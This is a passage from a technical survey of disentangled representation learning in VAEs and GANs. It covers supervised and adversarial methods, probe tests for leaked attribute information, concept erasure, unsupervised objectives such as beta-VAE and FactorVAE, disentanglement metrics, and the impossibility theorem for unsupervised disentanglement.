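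The two conditions of Shu and colleagues, restrictiveness and consistency, help explain why this works. Lighting batches train restrictiveness, because the decoder learns to change only the light when z₃ changes. The other batches train consistency, because the procedure clamps z₃ and the light in the images stays the same while other variables change. Batches that vary identity and the other remaining properties come up ten times as often as each of the other three kinds, because their 197 variables need more training.

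After training, Kulkarni and colleagues could encode one image of a face and turn the head or move the light by changing a single variable. On test images, the encoder's values followed the true angles reasonably well, except that the azimuth code had a break at 0 degrees, where the face looks straight ahead. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, Whitney's thesis on the same model, connects this break to the mirror symmetry of the face and suggests that the encoder learned a kind of switch between the two sides. The training procedure allows this because a batch specifies that only the azimuth changes, but not that faces at 1 degree and −1 degree should have similar codes. So even if a variable encodes only the azimuth, its scale on one side of the face may not carry over to the other.

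Kulkarni and colleagues compared DC-IGN with the same network trained as an ordinary VAE. To rotate a face with the ordinary VAE, they used the single variable that varied most as the face turned. DC-IGN did much better in the example images. However, an ordinary VAE may spread azimuth over several variables, and then no single variable could rotate the face well.

They also trained the model on rendered chairs, using about 1,200 designs for training and 150 for testing, with z₁ reserved for rotation. Some of the test chairs turned smoothly, while others jumped between a few distinct views. The model also had to fill in hidden parts, and in one case it added arms to a chair whose sides were out of view.

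The main limitation is that training needs batches in which only one factor, such as lighting, varies. A renderer can easily produce these, but collections of ordinary photographs rarely contain them. Multi-level VAEs, a later design, also pool the codes of a group but only require its members to share one factor.

### When the decoder ignores the labelled code

*Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) used a more common kind of label, which records who or what is in each image but not the pose or lighting. The model divides the code into a labelled code s for identity and a residual code z for the rest. Unlike M2's y, s is a vector of real numbers that the encoder computes from the image, so it can describe people who are not in the training set.

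Ordinary VAE training fails here because z comes from the same image as s and can hold everything the decoder needs, so the decoder can learn to ignore s. The reconstructions may then be excellent, but combining Anna's s with Ben's z gives Ben again. Mathieu and colleagues call this the degenerate solution. As in M2, the KL penalty discourages repeating the identity in z, but it is too weak to rule this out.

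Labels for the residual factors would make it easier to keep identity out of the residual code z. If we knew that a photograph of Anna and one of Ben had the same pose and lighting, we could swap their residual codes and require the decoder to reproduce both photographs, which would fail if z contained the identity. But such matched photographs are rare, and without them we have no picture of Anna in Ben's pose and lighting to compare with the decoder's output.

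### Swapped codes and a class-conditional adversary

Mathieu and colleagues trained their model with an adversary in place of the missing picture. The model, a hybrid of a VAE and a GAN, has two encoders that share their early layers. One computes s without randomness, and the other gives a mean and a standard deviation for each variable in z. The decoder, Dec(z, s), takes both codes.

Each training step uses two photographs of one person, x₁ and x₁′, and a photograph x₂ of someone else.

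- **Reconstruction.** The decoder rebuilds x₁ twice, once from z₁ and s₁, and once from z₁ and s₁′. The other photograph of the same person may have a different pose or light, so the second reconstruction encourages s to keep only what the two photographs share.
- **Swapping.** The decoder combines z₁ with s₂, which should show the second person in the pose and lighting of x₁. The adversary receives this image along with the second person's label, and estimates the probability that it is a real photograph of that person. The encoders and decoder learn to raise this probability.
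- **Training the adversary.** The adversary learns to give a high probability to the real x₂ and a low one to the swapped image, while the encoders and decoder stay fixed.

The loss adds one term to the VAE's two:

E[−log p(x|z, s)] + KL(q(z|x, s) ‖ p(z)) + λ L_gan

L_gan = log Disc(x, id) + log(1 − Disc(Dec(z, s), id))

Here Disc is the adversary's output, id is the label of the person the image should show, and λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. The adversary raises L_gan, and the encoders and decoder lower it.

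The adversary has to receive the identity label because an ordinary GAN discriminator only checks whether an image looks real. The decoder could pass that check by ignoring s₂ and reconstructing x₁. With the label, the adversary can also reject a realistic image of the wrong person, so the decoder has to get the identity from s₂, since z₁ comes from an image of someone else.

Mathieu and colleagues report that the model doesn't disentangle anything without the adversary, because the decoder ignores s. (They write once that it ignores z, but their explanation of the degenerate solution only makes sense for s.) When they trained s beforehand as part of an ordinary classifier and then froze it, the codes still separated, but the images and swaps were worse. Their description of the method is also inconsistent about whether the adversary is applied to images made from a random z. The listed algorithm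 includes this step, but they write in the main text that it made training unstable without improving the images.

To measure the separation, they trained a probe, a two-layer network with 256 hidden units, on each part of the code for three data sets. Sprites has 672 cartoon game characters in 20 animations each, and the probe predicted a character's attributes, such as body and hair type. NORB has photographs of toys in five categories. For Yale B, they used images of 28 people. The table gives test errors, which should be at chance level for a residual code without identity and near zero for a good labelled code.

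| Data set | Residual code z | Labelled code s | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | 59.8% | 5.2% | 60.7% |
| NORB | 79.9% | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| Yale B | 96.4% | 0.08% | 96.4% |

By this test, almost no identity information remained in z. The results for s are more impressive on Sprites and NORB, where the test characters and toys did not appear in training, than on Yale B, where the same people appeared in training and testing. On NORB, the error from s was 2.6% on the training set and 13.5% on the test set. Only 25 toys were available for training, and Mathieu and colleagues say the method seems to need examples covering the full range of variation.

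The probes tested only for identity, not for pose or lighting in s, so the evidence that s excludes pose and lighting comes from the swapped images. Pose and lighting transferred correctly in the Yale B images. The NORB images were poorer, particularly for varied categories such as planes.

As in M2, nothing separates the factors within z. A user can take the entire residual code from another photograph but, unlike in DC-IGN, can't identify the variable that controls lighting.

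### An adversary that acts on the code

The adversary in Mathieu and colleagues' model takes finished images as input. In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) applied the adversary to the code instead. They wanted to edit attributes such as glasses or a smile in CelebA photographs. Every training image has yes-or-no labels for the chosen attributes, but no pairs show the same face with and without glasses.

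The encoder E turns an image x into a code. The decoder D receives this code and the attribute labels y, and rebuilds the image. If the code already reveals whether the person wears glasses, the decoder can ignore the label, and changing it later will have no effect. This is the degenerate solution again. To prevent it, the adversary learns to predict the attributes from E(x), while the encoder and decoder minimise

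‖D(E(x), y) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − y | E(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, P is the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong labels, so the encoder lowers its loss by misleading the adversary. It can do this without removing the attribute. If the adversary were always wrong, reversing its answers would recover the attribute. Training the adversary further should eventually prevent this, but the method relies on the adversary learning fast enough.

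If the weight λ is too large, the code loses detail and the images become blurry, while if it is too small, changing the labels has little effect. Lample and colleagues found it critical to raise λ gradually, from 0, which makes the model an ordinary autoencoder, to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps. Because the adversary judges the code, adding a new attribute only requires giving the adversary another output. After training, the labels work as sliders, since the decoder accepts values between 0 and 1 and beyond that range.

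Lample and colleagues hired online workers to judge whether images were real photographs and whether the edited attribute had changed. After a change to the smile, 31.4% of the images passed as real, and 97.1% of the judgements matched the intended expression. After the mouth was opened or closed, 79.0% passed as real, and 66.2% of the judgements matched the intended change. For glasses, the figures were 45.3% and 76.6%. About 90% of unedited photographs passed as real, compared with at most 22.9% of the images edited by IcGAN, an earlier GAN-based editor.

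They took the edited images as confirmation that the code was free of the attributes, but a decoder could use the labels even if the attributes remained in the code. They don't report training a new probe on the code to check. They also didn't test whether edits preserved the person's identity, saying that unedited reconstructions were very accurate and that they had seen no problem.

### Leakage that the decoder disregards

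Good swapped images are weak evidence that z contains no identity information, and adversarial training may even make them misleading. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2018) argue in *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders* that an adversary on images may train the decoder to ignore leaked identity without training the encoder to remove it. If z₁ still contains Anna's identity but the decoder takes identity only from s₂, the swapped image is a perfect picture of Ben. The adversary then cannot detect the leak, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to remove it.

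Their alternative has no adversary and needs only pairs of images with the same identity. The first half of training, the forward cycle, resembles Mathieu and colleagues' method. The model encodes two images of the same person, swaps their labelled codes, and has to reconstruct both. The forward cycle alone permits the degenerate solution.

The reverse cycle starts from a code. The model draws a random z from the prior and decodes it twice, with labelled codes s₁ and s₂ from any two images. The results should show two different people in the same pose and light. The encoder then computes a residual code for each generated image, and the loss is the distance between the two:

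L_reverse = E ‖f_z(Dec(z, s₁)) − f_z(Dec(z, s₂))‖₁

where f_z is the part of the encoder that computes z. Any identity information that f_z picks up makes the two codes differ, so the loss penalises leakage directly. It trains only the encoder. The decoder therefore can't lower the loss by changing the images. Jha and colleagues also tried requiring both codes to match the z they had drawn, but found that comparing the codes with each other was easier to optimise and separated the factors better.

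The reverse loss doesn't rule out the degenerate solution by itself. It would be zero if the decoder ignored s, because the two generated images would then be identical. It would also be zero if the encoder gave every image the same z, although the forward cycle would then reconstruct badly. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments, in which it avoided the degenerate solution even with large residual codes.

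Jha and colleagues trained new probes on their own codes and on those of two adversarial models: the hybrid of Mathieu and colleagues, and an autoencoder by Szabó and colleagues that does not use the VAE's random codes. They added LineMod, a dataset of rendered images of 15 household objects from many angles. The table shows how often a probe identified the class from the residual code on test images, so lower is better.

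| Data set (size of z) | Autoencoder with adversary | VAE-GAN hybrid | Cycle-consistent VAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (16) | 96.1% | 66.8% | 17.6% | about 10% |
| MNIST (64) | 98.1% | 72.2% | 26.6% | about 10% |
| Sprites (512) | 99.6% | 12.0% | 11.5% | about 10% |
| LineMod (64) | 100.0% | 89.2% | 57.2% | about 7% |

The first column best supports their objection. Szabó and colleagues' autoencoder produced convincing swaps even though its residual codes revealed the class almost perfectly, so the decoder had evidently learned to ignore that information.

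The hybrid's results depend heavily on the dataset. On Sprites, a probe of the residual code performed close to chance, which agrees with Mathieu and colleagues' own probe. On MNIST, which they had tested only by looking at the images, a probe recovered the digit about two thirds of the time. Jha and colleagues, who had a competing method, obtained these results, so some of the gap could come from tuning. But the hybrid did well on Sprites in the same comparison, so a generally poor implementation is unlikely.

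The cycle-consistent VAE leaked the least in every comparison, but it still leaked substantially. A larger z raised the leakage on MNIST from 17.6% to 26.6%, and on LineMod the probe still identified the object 57% of the time. Jha and colleagues note that the LineMod objects have no common alignment, so a given viewpoint of the duck doesn't correspond to one of the cat. If the residual factors mean different things for different objects, it's unclear what a residual code without any object information would contain.

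Grundhuber and Habets (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction*, found the same kind of leakage in a speech network trained without an adversary. The network compresses a recording into a speech code, for the words and the speaker, and an acoustic code, for the room. Training exchanges acoustic codes between recordings. They froze the network and trained the same small probes on both codes to estimate the room's reverberation time. The estimates from the acoustic code had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true values, but the correlation from the speech code was still above 0.75.

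Grundhuber and Habets trace this to the swaps. When two speakers' acoustic codes are swapped, the decoder has to take the voice from the speech code, so any speaker information in the acoustic code is harmful, but the decoder can ignore room information in the speech code. Ratings of sound quality didn't reveal the problem, and one version of the network sounded competitive despite having no detectable separation.

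They conclude that speaker identity, at least, is effectively confined to the speech code. In one version, a probe identified the speaker 83.1% of the time from the speech code and 26.3% from the acoustic code. But random guessing among 100 speakers would be right about 1% of the time, so the acoustic code also retains a good deal of information about identity. They also note that their probes are deliberately simple, so the leakage could be greater.

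### Fresh probes on adversarially cleaned codes

Jha and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to Fader Networks in the same way, because an adversary that acts on the code trains the encoder directly. It is unclear, though, whether an attribute is gone from the code just because the adversary can't predict it from the code.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained one network to encode a tweet and a classifier to predict something harmless from the code, such as whether the tweet was positive or negative. An adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same code, and the encoder was trained to prevent this. (The race labels were estimated from dialect and location.) The adversary had the same role as in Fader Networks, though there was no decoder. Each attribute had two equally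 common values, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, which would usually count as success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its codes. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy with and without adversarial training of the encoder.

| Main task | Attribute | No adversary | With adversary |
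|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed at most about half of the accuracy above chance, and only about a sixth for gender. The new classifier had the same architecture and data as the adversary, so it had no advantage in size or information. Its accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had not seen in training.

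Overfitting doesn't explain the gap either. If the encoder had learned to remove the attribute only from its training examples, probes on those examples should have failed, but they reached 58.1% to 64.3%. A more likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing to defeat it. The encoder only needs to defeat the current version of that one network, whereas a new probe can train on a code that no longer changes.

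Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversarial loss, and groups of adversaries with different starting points. Each helped in some settings, but none was best in every setting or removed the leakage completely. Using five adversaries reduced the accuracy of predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the network couldn't learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg recommend never relying on the adversary's own score and instead checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

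Testing for leftover information with a fresh probe is now a familiar precaution, because an adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while the information is still recoverable. For example, *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026), a study of listeners' short responses in conversation, trains an adversary to remove the listener's identity and then uses a fresh probe to measure how much remains.

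Newer methods of adversarial removal have the same weakness. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that alter data to hide private attributes while keeping useful ones. A classifier predicting a private attribute from the altered data scores 0% if it does no better than always guessing the most common value, and 100% if it does as well as on the original data. On motion-sensor recordings from phones, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0% and 18% for the user's gender, but newly trained classifiers scored between 56% and 66%. On CelebA photographs, new classifiers scored between 83% and nearly 100% for whether the person was male, so some of the methods had hidden almost nothing.

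Chen and colleagues' alternative, which replaces each photograph with one chosen from a set of 4,096 others, lowered that last figure to 4.9%. But it loses much of what a residual code should keep. The score for whether the mouth was slightly open, which the method was not set up to preserve, fell to 67%.

Another approach replaces the adversary with a direct measure of statistical dependence. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether examples with similar codes also tend to have similar labels, for a chosen definition of similarity. With suitable definitions and unlimited data, it is zero only if the code and the label are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relationships. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use it to gradually remove attributes from the internal codes of language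 models. They report that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes after earlier methods are applied, including adversarial ones that retrain the language model itself.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC in a model with almost the same structure as a Fader Network. An encoder computes z from the input x, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the label c. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(z, c). They also prove what would follow if both terms reached zero.

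The proof assumes that x is a one-to-one function of c and some other content u, such as a face without its label, and that u and c are independent. It has three steps, in which H is entropy:

- z is a function of x, so the information that z carries about x is just H(z). Because z is independent of c, this equals H(z|c).
- Once c is known, x determines z, and perfect reconstruction means that z also determines x. So H(z|c) = H(x|c).
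- Once c is known, x and u also determine each other, so H(x|c) = H(u|c), which equals H(u) because u and c are independent.

The code therefore contains all the other content and nothing about the label. This supports the basic design of Fader Networks, in which reconstruction keeps the other content and a second term removes the label. The guarantee covers only a model that meets both conditions exactly, and training on finite data may not produce one.

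On short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, newly trained probes' accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, close to chance, while a classifier could still predict the person's profession 74% of the time. At a similar gender accuracy, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56% to 61%. In the result that Simai and colleagues highlight for codes from a LLaMA model, profession accuracy was higher, about 81%, but the probe still predicted gender 63% of the time.

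Even a code that is independent of identity doesn't guarantee correct swaps. To prove that changing c leaves u unchanged, Simai and colleagues must also assume that no rearrangement of the values of u leaves their distribution unchanged. Lighting can easily violate this assumption. If light comes from the left as often as from the right, a model could use z = 1 for light from the left in Anna's photographs and for light from the right in Ben's. The code would be independent of identity and every reconstruction could be perfect, but swapping the identity would move the light to the other side. Szabó and colleagues had already identified this kind of ambiguity in 2017.

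## 2016–2026: Learning factors without labels, and the proof that data alone cannot settle them

The methods described so far all need information about the images from an annotator or a renderer. From 2016, several groups tried to separate the factors of variation using images alone. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) gives three reasons to try: labels are costly, people learn factors without them, and annotators can be inconsistent or overlook factors that are hard to notice.

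### InfoGAN: making the code visible in the image

An ordinary GAN can use its noise variables in any combination, so a single variable may have no recognisable effect. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) divided the noise into a code c, intended for the main factors, and a remainder z. To make the generated image depend on c, it also rewarded the mutual information between the two, which is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about c.

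Computing this directly requires the true distribution of c given the image, which isn't available. InfoGAN therefore adds a network Q that guesses c from the image, and uses the lower bound

L_I = E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; G(z, c))

where H(c) is the entropy of the code, a constant. The full objective is V(D, G) − λL_I, where V is the usual GAN value. The discriminator D raises it, while G and Q lower it. In practice, each step draws a code, generates an image from it and trains both G and Q to make Q's guess correct. Q shares most of its layers with D, so it adds little computation.

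InfoGAN needs no labels, but the designer has to choose the form of c. For MNIST, Chen, Duan and colleagues used one variable with ten equally likely categories and two continuous variables. They reasoned that digit type, slant and stroke thickness are independent and prominent, so a generator trained to make the three variables recoverable from its images would probably use them to control these features.

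InfoGAN's L_I quickly reached about 2.30, the maximum for ten categories, so the category could be recovered almost perfectly from the images. Changing the category usually changed the digit, while the continuous variables controlled slant and width. Once each category was matched to a digit, the category variable could be used as a classifier with a 5% error rate, compared with 11.97% for M2 with 100 labels. On rendered faces, InfoGAN learned variables for the face's direction, elevation and lighting, as DC-IGN had with its specially grouped batches. It also learned one for the face's width, which DC-IGN had no separate variable for.

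The evidence for the continuous factors consists of latent traversals. The objective gives only a weak reason to expect interpretable factors, because any one-to-one transformation of the code c leaves the mutual information unchanged. Chen, Duan and colleagues themselves remark that it is easy to construct a perfect generative model with an arbitrarily bad code.

### β-VAE: a higher price for information

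Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made a smaller change to an existing model. They multiplied the KL penalty in the ELBO by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The penalty for using the lamp-angle variable rises from about 3.8 units in an ordinary VAE to about 15.2 at β = 4, so the variable has to improve the reconstruction by more than that.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes β as a limit on the capacity of the code that also encourages its variables to be independent. Both effects appear in the average KL penalty, which splits into the same two terms as in M2. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sets out, the average equals

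I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole collection of images. The first term is the information in the code, and the second pushes q(z) toward the prior, whose variables are independent. If lighting and expression vary independently in the photographs, independent latent variables might line up with them.

The first term also causes the method's main drawback. Kim and Mnih point out that a high β removes information from the code, which harms reconstruction and can leave too little information to recover the factors. The best β is an intermediate value, which Higgins and colleagues suggest finding with weakly labelled data or by inspecting the images. A person who picks the β with the clearest traversals supplies a kind of supervision, even though training uses no labels.

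### Penalising only the dependence between variables

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average KL penalty further, into three terms:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

The middle term is the total correlation (TC), which measures how far the latent variables are from being independent of each other. It is zero for independent variables and 0.51 for two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8. The last term compares each variable with its own prior. Chen, Li and colleagues argued that β-VAE worked because it put extra weight on the total correlation, so their model, β-TCVAE, multiplies only that term by β.

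Kim and Mnih arrived at the same idea independently. The objective of their model, FactorVAE, is

ELBO − γ TC

which matches β-TCVAE when γ = β − 1. The methods differ in how they estimate TC, which is difficult because q(z) depends on every image in the collection. FactorVAE uses an adversary:

1. The encoder computes codes for a batch of images.
2. The procedure shuffles each latent variable separately across the batch, so that one face's lighting value may end up with another face's expression value. This removes the dependence between variables but preserves the distribution of each one.
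3. The adversary learns to distinguish the original codes from the shuffled ones. Its output D(z) is the probability that a code is original.
4. The average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over original codes estimates TC, and the VAE learns to lower it.

β-TCVAE instead estimates q(z) from each batch with a reweighting formula. The estimate is biased, but it needs no second network.

Both groups reported a better trade-off between disentanglement and model quality than β-VAE. When Chen, Li and colleagues removed the penalty on I(x; z), the results hardly changed, which supports their emphasis on total correlation. But low total correlation is not enough. Kim and Mnih note that it is zero if the encoder returns the prior for every image, in which case the code contains no information about the image.

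### Putting a number on disentanglement

Judging latent traversals by eye is subjective and slow, especially when a fair comparison requires many images and several training runs. Researchers therefore developed disentanglement scores, which compare a code with known factors.

The mutual information gap (MIG), also by Chen, Li and colleagues, considers one factor at a time. It finds the two latent variables that carry the most information about the factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over K factors:

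MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Suppose a collection has four equally common faces, with two possible lights and two expressions, and a model gives them these codes:

| Light | Expression | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| left (0) | neutral (0) | 0 | 0 |
| left (0) | smiling (1) | 0 | 1 |
| right (1) | neutral (0) | 1 | 1 |
| right (1) | smiling (1) | 1 | 2 |

Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. z₁ determines the light exactly, so it carries 1 bit about the light. z₂ is the sum of the two factors. It determines the light when it is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, but not when it is 1, so it carries 0.5 bits about the light. The gap for light is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For expression, z₂ carries 0.5 bits and z₁ carries none, so the gap is again 0.5, and the MIG is 0.5.

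This code contains all the information about both factors, since expression equals z₂ − z₁. The MIG is below 1 because z₂ combines the two factors. If z₂ recorded only expression, the MIG would be 1. If z₂ remained the sum of the factors and z₁ became their difference, each variable would carry 0.5 bits about each factor, and the MIG would be 0.

DCI disentanglement, one of three measures that Eastwood and Williams (2018) defined in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, scores each latent variable separately. Computing it involves training a predictor for each factor and recording how much the predictor relies on each variable. A variable scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the variable's shares of importance across the factors, scaled so that equal shares have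 an entropy of 1. The overall score is the average across variables, weighted by their importance.

In the table, suppose the predictor for light uses only z₁, while the predictor for expression uses z₁ and z₂ equally. Two thirds of z₁'s importance then comes from predicting light and one third from predicting expression, so z₁ scores only 0.08. z₂ is used only for expression, so it scores 1. z₁ has three quarters of the total importance, which makes the weighted average 0.31. A predictor that used the variables differently would give a different score for the same code.

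The two measures can give opposite results. If two latent variables both record the light exactly and nothing else, DCI disentanglement is perfect, but the gap for light is zero.

Four other scores are common:

- The **β-VAE score** comes from generating images with one factor fixed and the others varying. A linear classifier has to work out which factor was fixed from the differences between the codes.
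- The **FactorVAE score** uses the same kind of images, but identifies the fixed factor from the latent variable that varies least.
- **Modularity** measures whether each variable has mutual information with at most one factor.
- **SAP** resembles the MIG, but compares how well the two best variables predict a factor instead of how much information they carry.

Kim and Mnih introduced the FactorVAE score after finding a β-VAE that did not represent rotation but still got 100% on the β-VAE score. The score's classifier could recognise the three factors that the model did represent and identify rotation by elimination.

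All six scores require either the true factors for many images or control over the process that generates the images. Researchers can therefore use them to evaluate a method on dSprites or Shapes3D, but not on unlabeled photographs.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that none of these objectives can work for arbitrary data. Their theorem concerns any model with two or more latent variables that are independent under the prior, so that p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). It states that infinitely many one-to-one maps f have both of these properties:

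- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every variable in f(z) depends on every variable in z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero for all i and j, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

The simplest case is the earlier example of a code that is disentangled but not identifiable, in which z₁ controls the lamp, z₂ controls the smile and both have independent standard normal priors. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives

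u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The rotation leaves the prior unchanged because a code's density depends only on the sum of its squared coordinates. A second decoder undoes the rotation by computing z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and then runs the first decoder on them.

A face with the lamp at z₁ = 2 and a neutral expression at z₂ = 0 has the new code u₁ = u₂ = 1.41. Both codes have a squared length of 4, so their prior density is the same, and the second decoder produces the same face. This holds for every face, so the two models give every image the same probability. But raising u₁ by 1 raises z₁ by 0.71 and lowers z₂ by 0.71, which both moves the lamp and narrows the smile.

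More photographs can't distinguish the two models, because both predict the same photographs. Total correlation doesn't help either, since it is zero for both codes. A few photographs with known lamp angles would help, because the angle depends on z₁ alone in the first model and on a mixture of u₁ and u₂ in the second.

Other distributions have the same problem. For example, we can convert two uniform variables to standard normals, rotate the pair and convert back. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from their mixtures, had known since 1999 that nonlinear mixtures have no unique solution. They added an explicit construction in which every variable mixes all the factors.

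The theorem shows that for any model that separates the factors, a thoroughly mixed one fits the images equally well. Unsupervised training might still favour the model that separates them because of, for example, the architecture or the form of the encoder. Locatello and colleagues call such influences inductive biases and say that both the model and the data need them: the model has to favour some solutions over others, and the data has to be such that the favoured solution is the right one. The proof also allows any decoder, including one that undoes a rotation, so the theorem no longer applies if we have grounds for ruling out such decoders.

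### A test with more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three related methods, AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, on seven data sets. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the capacity of the code so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise the mismatch between q(z) and a prior with independent variables.

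The data sets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colour, noise or background, Shapes3D, and two image collections, one of cars and one of toys. Each method was trained on each data set with six regularisation strengths (settings of β or its equivalent) and 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and other chance events in training. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latent variables.

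**Random seeds mattered more than the method.** On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one. No method was consistently best, though some might have done better with settings outside the range the study fixed in advance.

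**None of the label-free measures that Locatello and colleagues tried reliably identified the good models.** Reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the ELBO and estimated total correlation had no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. Chen, Li and colleagues had reported a strong link between low total correlation and high MIG, which seems to conflict with this result, but they had plotted averages for each value of β. Those averages hide the differences between seeds, which matter to someone who has to choose a particular trained model.

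Locatello and colleagues then tried choosing settings on a data set with labels and transferring them to one without. They compared a model trained with the chosen setting and a new seed against a model picked at random. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same data set and score, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when both the data set and the score changed. Random choice would give about 50%. Even with a perfect setting, the seed would still be random. Later experiments tested the obvious remedy of using a few labels to choose among trained models.

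**The mean codes were correlated.** Training samples codes from the encoder's distribution and applies the penalties to those samples, but researchers usually use the distribution's mean as the code. As regularisation grew stronger, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

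The encoder's noise can make the samples nearly uncorrelated even when their means are strongly correlated. Suppose the means of two variables each have a variance of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.8. If the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each, the correlation between the samples is only 0.08. The penalty on the samples almost vanishes, but the correlation of 0.8 remains for anyone who uses the means.

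**Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably make learning from few examples easier.** One argument for disentanglement is that a classifier should need fewer examples if each factor has its own variable. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each model's code, and divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. This ratio was not reliably higher for models with higher scores. Overall accuracy did rise with most of the scores on dSprites and its variants, but much less clearly on other data sets. The scores may also partly measure how much information a code contains, and more information would help a classifier whether or not the factors are separate.

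This last result is weaker evidence against disentanglement than the other results are against the methods. Few of the models separated the factors well, so the study provides little evidence about the benefits of separating them. Locatello and colleagues also didn't test whether people found the codes easier to interpret.

### Why VAEs sometimes succeed anyway

In the theorem, the rotated and unrotated models are equivalent because they give every image the same probability. But a VAE maximises the ELBO, which is lower than the log-probability by the encoder's error, and that error can change when the code rotates.

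Suppose a photograph determines the lamp variable to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and the smile variable to within 0.5, with independent errors. A standard encoder can represent this exactly, because it outputs a separate standard deviation for each variable. After the 45-degree rotation, the errors in u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of −0.92, which such an encoder can't represent. Its best approximation lowers the ELBO by about 0.96 units per image, so training favors the unrotated model. If both standard deviations were the same, the rotation would not lower the ELBO, and training would favor neither model.

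More generally, the encoder favours decoders in which different latent variables change the pixels in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), except that the directions can change from one image to another. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) credit Reizinger and colleagues (2022) and Allen (2024) with proving this connection. Simon and colleagues argue that it explains more of the success of VAEs than total correlation does. Normalizing flows, which are generative models built from invertible networks, are also trained to make their variables independent, yet standard flows don't separate the factors.

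They tested this by replacing the standard encoder distribution in a β-VAE with a more flexible one that can represent correlated errors. The more flexible encoder can match the prior better, so it should have helped if independence were what mattered. Instead, the average MIG over ten seeds fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on Shapes3D. DCI disentanglement roughly halved on dSprites and fell by two thirds on Shapes3D. Results again varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.179 for the β-VAE's MIG on Shapes3D.

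The preference for perpendicular directions helps only if the factors have perpendicular effects. Otherwise it favours directions that mix the factors, as PCA does when a lamp and a smile both brighten the cheeks.

### Proofs that assume perpendicular effects

Simon and colleagues turned this preference into an assumption about the data and proved that it can make the factors identifiable without labels. Their main condition is that the Jacobian matrix of the true image-generating process has perpendicular columns for every possible combination of factor values. Each column corresponds to one factor and records how each pixel responds to a small change in it.

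A further condition applies to any two models in the allowed class that generate the same images. If one model's directions turn relative to the other's as the factors change, some of this turning must appear when the factors vary one at a time. The generating process must also be smooth and invertible, so that two different settings of the factors never produce the same image.

Given these conditions, Simon and colleagues prove identifiability in two cases:

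- The factors are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- The factors may depend on each other, but each has a limited range, and every combination of values within those ranges is possible.

The first case excludes the rotation example, which has two Gaussian factors. This exclusion matters when the lamp and the smile have equally strong, perpendicular effects, because the rotated variables then have perpendicular effects too.

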